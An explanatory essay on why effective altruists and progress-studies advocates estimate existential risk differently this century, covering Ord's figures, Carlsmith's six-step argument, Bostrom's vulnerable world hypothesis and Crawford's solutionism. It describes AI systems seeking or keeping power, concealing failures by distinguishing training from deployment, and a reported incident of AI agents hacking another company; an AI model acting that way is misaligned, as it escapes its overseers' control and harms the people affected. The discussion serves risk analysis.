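# Why progress studies and effective altruism give different estimates of existential risk this century

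## The two movements and what an estimate of existential risk measures

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out, or that some other event permanently destroys most of its potential. Estimates of this risk for this century vary widely, including between two related social movements, effective altruism and progress studies. Many effective altruists, who try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good, put the risk at several per cent or more; the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six. Many people in progress studies, who want science, technology and economic growth to go faster, put it lower or decline to give a number.

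In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford (2024) trace effective altruism and progress studies to the same circle of Californian technologists and policy-minded economists, and to a shared belief that technology does more than anything else to shape human life. In the dialogue, Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, speaks for effective altruism, and Jason Crawford, who founded the organisation The Roots of Progress, speaks for progress studies.

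### How each movement arose

According to Collier, effective altruism grew out of groups with different concerns between about 2007 and 2009. At Oxford, Ord and William MacAskill were developing Giving What We Can, which then dealt only with global poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were deciding that GiveWell, their charity evaluator, should concentrate on poverty too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a superintelligent machine would wipe out humanity. Crawford instead describes a single line of thought that began with Peter Singer's argument that a true altruist would give where the money helps most, led to spreadsheets of lives saved per dollar, and then extended to the unborn and therefore to extinction. Collier replies that the strands were separate from the start and have never fully merged.

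Her version matters when comparing risk estimates, because an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets need not have a view about extinction. The high estimates come mainly from longtermists. MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. But Collier, who shares an office with much of Berkeley's AI safety community, says that she is not a longtermist. She worries about AI because of what it may do in the next few decades.

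Progress studies got its name from *We Need a New Science of Progress*, an article that Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published in The Atlantic in July 2019. By progress they meant the "combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past two centuries, and they complained that no broad intellectual movement studied how it happens or tried to speed it up. Small differences in pace add up over a generation. If living standards improve by 1% a year, children end up 35% better off than their parents, and at 3% they end up about two and a half times as well off. Their proposed field would prescribe as well as explain, which made it "closer to medicine than biology". One of their examples was the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1980 gave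 scientists under 40 twelve times as much money as those over 50, and by 2019 gave the older group five times as much as the younger. Hardly anyone was asking whether this change was an improvement. The article doesn't mention extinction, and the closest it comes is a sentence on climate change and natural disasters.

Crawford had started writing about progress two years earlier. He gives several motives for the movement: the last few centuries of progress are the best thing that ever happened to humanity, they vindicate the Enlightenment values of reason, science and liberty, and progress seems to have slowed over the past fifty years or so. Institutions soon followed the article. They include the magazine Works in Progress (2020) and a think tank, the Institute for Progress (2022), according to a timeline in *I wrote a 4k word BBC Future article on Progress Studies*, a post on the movement's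 forum. Crawford's staff biography at Roots of Progress, *Jason Crawford*, lists grants from the Mercatus Center, which Cowen has directed, and from Open Philanthropy, which Collier calls the biggest funder in effective altruism.

The progress movement is as mixed as effective altruism. Crawford counts among its members libertarians who think it a moral duty to make the economy grow, "supply-side progressives" on the left, people on the right who talk of "American dynamism", campaigners for more housing and reformers of scientific institutions. Cowen fits neither movement's stereotype. In an interview about his book *Stubborn Attachments*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, summarised his position as being that the long-term future of humanity comes first, which a longtermist could accept, and that the way to protect it is to maximise sustainable growth.

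Outsiders often confuse progress studies with effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", which is younger and much less cautious. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. Crawford rejected it soon after the dispute over control of OpenAI in late 2023. In his blog essay *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, he calls it a meme with an attractive mood and little philosophy. He considers safety a part of progress that engineers and good governance have to achieve. He contrasts "solutionism", the attitude that problems are real and people can solve them, with "full speed ahead". Since he accepts that technology can do harm, his disagreement with longtermists must be about something else.

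### Steering and accelerating

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the two outlooks in 2021, in what he called a somewhat cartoonish way. He wrote that they agree about the past, above all about how much good the Industrial Revolution did. Effective altruists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb to any list of turning points, because they first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Looking ahead, progress advocates fear that science and growth are slowing, whereas longtermists fear that people will mismanage progress. Longtermists therefore favour speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which is now usually called differential technological development. According to Daniel, effective altruists find progress advocates too indiscriminate in their optimism, while progress advocates suspect that the risks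 are unreal, or that little except innovation in general can reduce them.

He also acknowledged that he had not explained in any detail why at least some progress advocates put existential risk this century so much lower.

Crawford (2021) thought the description fair, and in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (XR stands for existential risk) he compares humanity to passengers in a car on the highway of progress. Everyone in the argument agrees that the trip is good and that going faster would be better, as long as the car doesn't crash. People worried about existential risk think the car is out of control and want a firmer grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down, and they consider better steering necessary but secondary.

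Comparing progress to a vehicle is useful, but it leaves out the odds of a crash. A passenger who puts them at 15% may still want more speed, if he thinks it's best to cross the dangerous stretch quickly. Another who puts them at 1% may want better brakes, because a crash would be so bad. Some replies to Crawford were also about priorities more than odds. One commenter denied that anybody was proposing to stop progress and argued that extra money does more good when spent on avoiding existential catastrophe, because the world spends almost nothing on that and around 2% of its output on research and development. Someone could accept or reject that argument without changing their estimate of the risk much.

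### Which event, by when, and on what condition

Before comparing two estimates one has to check that they answer the same question, and often they do not.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Extinction risk is only the chance that humanity dies out. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, and the main forecasting study in this field sets the threshold at a tenth of all people within five years. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A tyranny that could never be overthrown could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people.

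Even careful definitions of existential risk differ in edge cases. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the term, wrote in 2003 of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, refers instead to threats to humanity's future. If machines outlived every human being and flourished, the podcast's wording would plainly cover the case, but it is arguable whether Bostrom's would. Ordinary usage is looser. Crawford suggested that ending poverty a century later than necessary should itself count as a global catastrophe, or close to one. A commenter answered that mass poverty, though an outrage, probably falls outside the technical term, because it was the normal condition before industry and did not threaten civilisation.

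Confusion over what counts as an existential catastrophe is worst in discussions of AI. The usual shorthand is "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Collier has heard many discussions in which one person meant extinction and the other meant humans living on in a kind of nature reserve run by AI. If the first person says 2% and the second says 20%, a listener learns very little about whether they disagree.

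Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. From late 2026, "this century" has about 74 years left, while "the next hundred years" is about a third longer. If the annual risk is constant, a one-in-six risk over a hundred years is equivalent to a risk of about 12.6% over 74 years.

The same beliefs can also give different estimates, depending on what the question assumes and which outcome it covers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that powerful AI (AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts) arrives by 2100. If it arrives, she sees a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by that date, and she expects half of those catastrophes to be extinctions. Her estimate of the risk is then 10% if powerful AI is assumed to arrive and 6% if it is not, and her estimate of the chance that powerful AI causes extinction by 2100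 is 3%. None of these figures is her total for existential risk, which would also include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats.

Less obviously, an estimate of existential risk also depends on what it assumes people will do about the danger. A warning gives the chance of catastrophe if nobody makes a further effort, and it should be higher than a forecast that allows for the efforts people will probably make. Someone who expects society to respond well to its problems will see a wide gap between the two, so their forecast may seem to contradict a longtermist's warning.

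### From a century to a year

A risk spread over a century is easier to compare with other claims once it has been turned into an annual hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call the hazard h and suppose that it stays constant. To survive a hundred years humanity must survive each of them, so the chance of survival is (1 − h) multiplied by itself a hundred times. If p is the risk over the century, then (1 − h)^100 = 1 − p, and therefore

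h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/100).

A one-in-six risk over a century is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%. For a 1% risk over the century, the annual risk is about 0.01%. *The Crux*, an essay on the two movements, works in the other direction, from an annual risk of 0.1%.

| Annual hazard | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
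| 0.18% | 17% (one in six) | 84% | about 550 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | about 10,000 years |

The highest and lowest annual risks in the table, 0.18% and 0.01%, both look tiny, and people have little intuition for numbers that small. Over a thousand years, though, catastrophe is likely at the higher rate and unlikely at the lower one.

In Patel's interview with Cowen, *The Great Reset* (2020), Cowen recalled having estimated, half as a joke, that "we had another good 700 or 800 years left in us". He reasoned that the chance of a major war is small in any one year, but that one will come over a long enough period. This assumes a constant hazard, and if we read his 700 or 800 years as an average wait, it converts to roughly 0.13% a year, or 12 to 13% a century. That puts a founder of progress studies within a few percentage points of Ord. The two figures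 are only loosely comparable, because Cowen was speaking off the top of his head and meant the end of civilisation as we know it, which need not mean that everyone dies. Even so, we can't infer a person's estimate from the movement they belong to.

Many longtermists reject the assumption that the hazard is constant. They think humanity is passing through a time of perils, a limited period in which technology makes catastrophe unusually likely. On that view, 0.18% is only an average for this century. The hazard might be far higher in the decade when some dangerous technology matures and close to zero afterwards, in which case the forecast would not include the 84% in the table.

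### Probability and value

How likely a catastrophe is and how much it would be worth paying to prevent it are separate questions. If a project lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp, and avoiding a catastrophe has value V, the project's expected benefit is Δp × V. The probability of catastrophe without the project, p, does not appear in this product, but it limits Δp, because a project cannot lower the probability by more than p.

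Several of the best-known disputes between the movements concern V alone. People who discount the future, or who care far more about people alive now than about those who may never exist, will put V lower than longtermists do. Crawford leans towards the second view and wondered whether it was the real crux. One reply recast his road trip analogy as a contrast between holidaymakers, who enjoy the journey and have little time, and emigrants permanently leaving a bad country, who care mainly about arriving and don't mind driving slowly. The two groups may agree exactly on how dangerous the road is.

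Crawford feared that existential-risk reasoning works like Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration, so that anyone who accepts it can be talked into giving up almost anything. He specified that he meant the change in risk an action brings about (Δp), not the size of the risk. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in humanity's expansion into space. Crawford asked whether a thousandth of a percentage point would then be worth ten thousand years. One respondent said yes, in the abstract, but doubted that anyone could recognise so small a reduction. Others answered that the reductions at issue are not minute, and one guessed that AI safety researchers as a group might lower the total risk by about three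 percentage points. Evidence could bear on that guess, because it is a factual claim about Δp. The rest of the exchange would have gone the same way whether the total risk was 17% or 2%.

*The Crux* presents a thought experiment with stipulated probabilities. Under one set of policies, the economy grows at 1% a year and humanity has a 2% chance of lasting a thousand years and then building an immense, stable civilisation. Under the other, growth is 2.5% and the chance is 1%. Maximising expected value favours slow growth, because the extra percentage point of survival outweighs everything else. But someone who refuses to base policy on such small chances would pick fast growth, since humanity will probably not last either way and people would be richer in the meantime. Cowen, according to the essay's account of a conversation with him, regards betting on futures with less than about a 2% chance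 as Pascalian, so it is unclear which he would choose.

The two questions are linked in one direction, because beliefs about risk affect V. If civilisation is likely to end within several centuries whatever anyone does, there is less future to protect, and faster growth in the remaining time looks better. *The Crux* draws an odd conclusion from Cowen's own argument, that prioritising a higher growth rate makes most sense for somebody who thinks humanity is doomed, but not soon. A preference for growth over safety is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks the risk is low.

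## Why effective altruists put the risk at several per cent or more

The best-known high estimates come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives a figure for each cause of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
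| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

Unaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If the causes are independent, the rows combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total of one in six. Unaligned AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows account for nearly all of the combined risk.

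### How Ord reached his figures

Ord bases his estimate of the risk from natural disasters on how long humans have lasted, about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature posed a constant risk r per century, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − r)^2000. With a risk of 1% a century, that chance is about one in 500 million. With 0.15% it is 5%, and with 0.01% it is 82%. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly below 1% a century. Fossils suggest a figure similar to Ord's, since mammal species commonly last roughly a million years.

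Human-made risks have no such record. Humanity has had the means to destroy itself only since the middle of the twentieth century, and eighty years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk. Humanity would have had an 86% chance of getting from 1945 to today if the risk were one in six per century, and a 99.9% chance if it were one in a thousand. Someone who thought the two risk levels equally likely in 1945 should now give the higher one a 46% probability.

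So Ord had to rely on judgement. In *האיש שהחליט לחקור את הסיכוי שהאנושות תושמד במאה הקרובה*, an interview with the Israeli newspaper Globes, he said his general reason for thinking the risk high was that humanity's power has grown quickly, while its wisdom in using that power has grown slowly and haltingly. He also said that this century's risks are a hundred times as large as the natural ones. The figures in his book imply a ratio of more than a thousand.

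Ord has suggested a one in five chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AI with general human-level ability arrives this century. His overall estimate for AI is one in ten, which implies about even odds of that arrival. He asked readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, because he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. A 10% estimate meant this way is compatible with 3% or 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* repeats his caveat and warns that people may anchor on the numbers anyway. Ord's figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks.

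### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in February 2024, Ord reviewed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that none of the risks had changed that much. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed.

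Climate risk fell partly because emissions are heading for the lower end of the standard scenarios, which Ord credits in part to human efforts. Climate scientists also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range lowered the estimated risk without making anyone safer, because the danger had always been smaller than estimated.

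On nuclear war, Ord pointed to the Russian invasion of Ukraine and to the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the philanthropic money for arms reduction, had also withdrawn its funding. Ord had kept his original figure low partly because nobody knows of a way that a war with existing arsenals would cause extinction, but a war with larger arsenals might.

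Ord was discouraged that international unity over Covid lasted only a few months and that governments then spent so little on preparing for the next pandemic. But he was encouraged that scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens, though he worried that AI would help more people engineer dangerous ones.

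Ord took some comfort from the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which have learned from a vast amount of human moral judgement and are not inherently agents. He also welcomed governments' new interest in AI but disliked the race between big companies. The shift to language models is less reassuring now that companies use AI agents widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Ord's estimate covers a century, so Hubinger's annual risk is at least ten times Ord's, even though Hubinger counts only extinction.

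### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Ord's figure for AI is close to a single judgement. Carlsmith (2021) broke a similar judgement into six claims about the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
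| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
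| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans well may therefore try to gain power, or to avoid losing it, even though nobody built it to do so. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

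His 65% for feasibility was a forecast of AI progress made in 2021, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave 80% for incentives because so many valuable tasks seem to need planning. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems will be good enough.

He was least sure about the difficulty of building safe systems. Developers select systems for how they behave in training, and do not directly control or understand the goals behind that behaviour. But a system with imperfect goals only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and developers can limit both those situations and its abilities. Testing should also catch many failures unless a system conceals them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its own claims to Carlsmith's, lists a precondition relevant to concealment, which is that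 some systems must be able to tell whether they are in training or in use.

A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. Humanity has held back before, building less nuclear power after accidents and avoiding human cloning. But corrections could come too late if AI improves very quickly, or if safer systems cost more and careful companies lose out to careless ones. He therefore put the probability that enormous damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power at 40%.

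Multiplying Carlsmith's figures for the six claims gives about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the claims. His answer ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Faster AI progress alone would not easily explain the increase. Even if the feasibility of such systems and the incentives to build them were both certain, his original figures for the other steps would give only 9.9%, so he had probably become more worried about control as well. By the same calculation, anyone who now takes the arrival of such systems for granted would put the risk at roughly 10%, unless they disagree with his estimates for the remaining steps.

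### Can a chain of probabilities be trusted?

Splitting an argument into steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so adding steps lowers the product. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. When estimating later steps, people also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have already come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three failures has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each failure has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying those averages gives a 9% chance that all three happen. The correct figure is 26%, because the failures tend to occur together. Catastrophe could also come by a route that skips one of the steps, so the product is a lower bound.

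Biases can also push estimates too high. A detailed story can seem more probable than it is, and a short argument can leave out steps it depends on. Carlsmith admits that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that most of the people he talks to about AI already worry about it.

As a check, he restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also recast it as a list of ways for things to go well, and got about a 95% chance that they would. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He replies that guessing the total directly has biases of its own, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. The objection is a good reason to widen the range around 5%, but it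 doesn't show whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

### Technologies nobody has invented yet

Ord's table sets aside 1 in 30 for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why such dangers might exist by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, and Bostrom puts this down to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been especially careful.

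Nick Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, but nobody knew they would be necessary when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people some would have done it.

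Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, which need not be an existential catastrophe.

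A black ball could also cause a catastrophe without any fanatics. It might give rival powers a strong reason to strike first, reward millions of people for slightly harmful acts that add up to ruin, or contain a hidden danger. During the Second World War, scientists had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Fortunately, they were right that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

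A long run of safe inventions is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that all values of that chance initially seem equally likely. After n safe inventions, the probability that the next m are also safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a thousand safe inventions, the next one is 99.9% likely to be safe, but there is only an even chance that the next thousand all will be. The calculation assumes that later inventions are no more powerful than earlier ones, which could understate the risk. But it also starts by giving a lot of weight to high chances of a black ball, and someone who starts with a more optimistic view will get a lower estimate of the risk.

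Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether science will ever find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He thinks it probably will if present institutions continue. He points out that the Hiroshima bomb would once have seemed impossible, because it destroyed a city by bringing together, in the right way, two inert pieces of material that were each small enough for one person to carry. He suspects that training explains part of the disagreement, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter and most economists do not. Economists helped to found progress studies, so this conjecture, if correct, might account for some of the gap.

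Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing advocates of technology, argues instead that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. If so, the safe record so far is stronger evidence than Bostrom allows. Bostrom does not claim that his hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He attaches no date or probability to it, so deriving an estimate of several per cent from it requires further assumptions.

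### Survivorship

Another weakness of the record is that only survivors can study it. They will find that humanity did not die out, however high the risk was.

If a thousand planets each face a 1% risk of extinction per century and another thousand each face a 50% risk, about 990 of the safer planets and 500 of the dangerous ones will still have inhabitants after a century, all with the same record of survival. Philosophers disagree about what an inhabitant should conclude from that record. If she thinks of herself as a random survivor from all the planets, she should be about 66% confident that hers is one of the safer ones. If she reasons that she could not have observed anything except survival, she should stay at the 50% she started with.

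This problem affects some kinds of evidence much more than others. Nobody could observe the past extinction of humanity, but people can observe the extinction of other species, so the fossil record gives Ord's estimate of natural risk some independent support. A disaster that killed a third of humanity would also have left many people to record it, so the absence of any such disaster from modern technology is reasonable evidence of safety, at least for existing technologies.

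Near misses can also help in estimating the risk, although experts interpret them very differently. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on a list of Cold War incidents, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis alone ending in nuclear war at between a third and a half. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller looked at the same history and held that the probability was very low throughout.

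### Thorstad's criticism

In a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the risks", the philosopher David Thorstad argues that existential risk is substantially lower than many leading effective altruists think. His first case study was Ord's figure for climate change, which he considers much too high. Ord later revised it downward. But climate change contributes only a tenth of a percentage point to Ord's total of about 17%, so even reducing it to zero would barely change the total.

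Thorstad's wider criticism matters more. In his Bio(un)ethical interview, he discussed what he calls "regression to the inscrutable", the tendency to give the largest estimates to the threats that outsiders find hardest to check. Ord's table fits this description. He gives 0.1% or less to climate change and asteroid impacts, which scientists can model, and between 3% and 10% to AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions. Thorstad also holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and a one in six chance of losing humanity's future within a century is such a claim. *Critical Review of The Precipice* urges similar caution because people very often exaggerate risks to humanity and lose credibility by doing so, a warning Ord also gives in his book.

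Longtermists can reply that we should expect this pattern even if the estimates are right. People have had time to study and reduce familiar dangers, and have survived them so far, but new technologies offer no such reassurance. A confident estimate of 0.1% for AI would need evidence too. Carlsmith adds that people who refuse to forecast still bet on the future by how they act. These replies are reasons to doubt that the risk is tiny, but they are much weaker evidence that it is 10% rather than 1%. Support for the higher figure has to come from particular claims about AI and pathogens.

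In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists overstate the value of reducing existential risk by treating a cut in one period's risk as a cut in the risk over all time, ignoring the other dangers that remain, and neglecting how populations change. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disagrees in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, but their dispute is about the value of reducing the risk and doesn't settle how large the risk is.

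### What the high estimates require people to believe

Someone who gets to several per cent through AI, as Carlsmith does, has to believe that systems able to outplan people will probably exist within decades, that training and testing will leave some of them with dangerous goals, and that people will deploy them anyway. They also have to believe that the resulting harm could grow beyond human control. Moderate differences over these steps have a large effect on the total. Suppose two people accept Carlsmith's figures for feasibility, incentives and whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. If one puts 20% on each of the three remaining steps and the other puts 60% on each, their totals are 0.4% and 10.7%.

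The high estimates for biotechnology assume that people will learn to make pathogens much worse than natural ones, that someone with this ability will release one deliberately or by accident, that defences will not keep up, and that the resulting pandemic could kill everyone or leave survivors who never recover. One longtermist who replied to Crawford in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* thought that known technologies could not yet kill most of the world's population, although secret state programmes might have developed something that could. The estimates are therefore mostly about future abilities.

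The high estimates also assume that institutions will often respond too late or too weakly, even after clear warnings. Even so, Carlsmith's figures imply a 60% chance that humanity keeps some of its power after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Beliefs about institutions affect the estimates for AI, pandemics and unforeseen inventions. A person who expects governments, companies and scientists to correct their mistakes in time will lower all three, and can reach a total far below Ord's without disputing anything he says about the technology.

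## Why progress advocates expect catastrophe to be avoided

Progress advocates who expect humanity to avoid catastrophe expect people to notice the dangers of new technology and deal with them, as they have with earlier technologies. Jason Crawford has argued this in blog essays, a book-length series and a newsletter.

### Safety as a product of progress

Crawford's *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress) starts with how dangerous life used to be. Mortality was high as far back as anyone can measure it, and a shipwreck, malaria or a mining accident could kill people quickly at any age. Technology removed many of these dangers and added new ones, such as boiler explosions, car crashes and radiation. On balance people became much safer, and Crawford considers this safety as much an achievement of progress as wealth.

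For a long time, people made new technologies safer only after they had caused harm. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost their hands to radiation damage. Engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. Crawford calls this method reliable but says its one drawback was "that people had to die" first. During the twentieth century, people began to demand more care in advance. Developers tested self-driving cars and gene therapies far more thoroughly than their predecessors tested the first cars and drugs. Crawford considers this change rational, because someone who might catch cholera any day has less reason to worry about a new machine than someone whose life is otherwise safe. If he is right, societies get more careful as they get safer, so nineteenth-century accidents are a poor guide to how people will handle the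 next invention.

Falling death rates are much better evidence about ordinary safety than about existential risk, though. Suppose a technology saves a million lives a year but carries a 0.1% annual chance of killing all eight billion people. On average, it would kill eight million people a year. Yet there is a 90% chance that a century would pass without the disaster, and the statistics would then show only the lives saved.

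### Fire and Underwriters Laboratories

Crawford's most detailed example in *No silver bullet*, published by The Roots of Progress, is city fires. Large parts of London burned down in 1135, 1212 and 1666, and Boston had great fires in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872. By the early 1900s, advanced societies had mostly stopped fires from spreading over many blocks.

People needed many inventions to control fires. Steam pumps threw more water, hoses let firefighters get closer, hydrants supplied the pumps, and professional crews replaced rowdy volunteers. Early warning matters a great deal because fire is a chain reaction, and something that doubles every minute is about a thousand times larger after ten minutes. Telegraphs, telephones and smoke detectors shortened the delay, and automatic sprinklers almost removed it. Builders replaced wood with brick and concrete. After people died trapped inside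 the Iroquois Theatre in 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in 1911, new rules dealt with exits and locked doors.

Electric light replaced many open flames, but at first its badly made wiring caused more fires than the switch prevented. William Henry Merrill Jr., a young electrical engineer, inspected the untried electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The fair had no major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, and Underwriters Laboratories opened the next year. Fire insurers backed it because they paid for fire damage. The laboratory tested products and certified those that passed, and manufacturers came to want its label because customers trusted it. The Roots of Progress reports that arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances.

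Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* proposes a similar arrangement for AI. To price the risk, insurers would set standards, pay for safety research and audit companies. They would also want people to adopt AI, since that would create a new market for insurance.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that American insurers historically founded laboratories and institutes to protect both cities and their own profits from foreseeable risks. But it reports that insurers are now raising premiums and refusing to renew policies in places exposed to natural disasters. An insurer can leave a market when the danger grows, and it can't lose more than its capital. So although it has a strong financial reason to prevent a billion-dollar AI accident, it has no additional financial reason to prevent extinction if a trillion-dollar accident would already bankrupt it.

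Crawford expects safety in AI and biotechnology to come from many layers of defence, as it did with fire. If four safeguards each stop 90% of accidents and fail independently, only one accident in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if 1% of accidents can defeat all four for the same reason, about one in 100 gets through, and a fifth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. Unlike fire, a human attacker would search for gaps in the defences, and a capable AI with the wrong goal might too.

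### Solutionism and complacent optimism

In his plea on The Roots of Progress, Crawford contrasts solutionists with complacent optimists, who dismiss the risks of AI, and defeatist pessimists, who stress them in order to slow or stop progress. Solutionists eagerly look for risks so that they can fix them and carry on. Crawford argues that this is necessary even if AI never develops goals of its own, because simple bugs could cause disasters if software runs planes, power plants and financial markets. He also argues that people are already worried, and that if technologists offer no plan under which AI development continues, governments will adopt some other plan.

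His own plan, given to Collier and Crawford's readers in 2024, includes thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, company policies that plan ahead for more capable systems, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposes licences for chips or training runs, and new agencies with the power to approve AI systems before release, especially if they demand proof of safety. This leaves open what happens when a test goes badly and the company wants to release the system anyway. Fire safety depended partly on building codes that required materials to pass specified tests. So his example supports stronger regulation than he recommends for AI, unless AI regulators would be much worse than building inspectors. He fears they would be, and that AI would end up like nuclear power, with progress stalled for decades.

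The psychologist Steven Pinker is associated with a more sweeping optimism. In *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, Crawford lists him among the "New Optimists", whose opponents accuse them of being blind to risks such as nuclear war. In a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker took nuclear war seriously, but he thought many other scenarios were exaggerated and that constant warnings of doom make people fatalistic.

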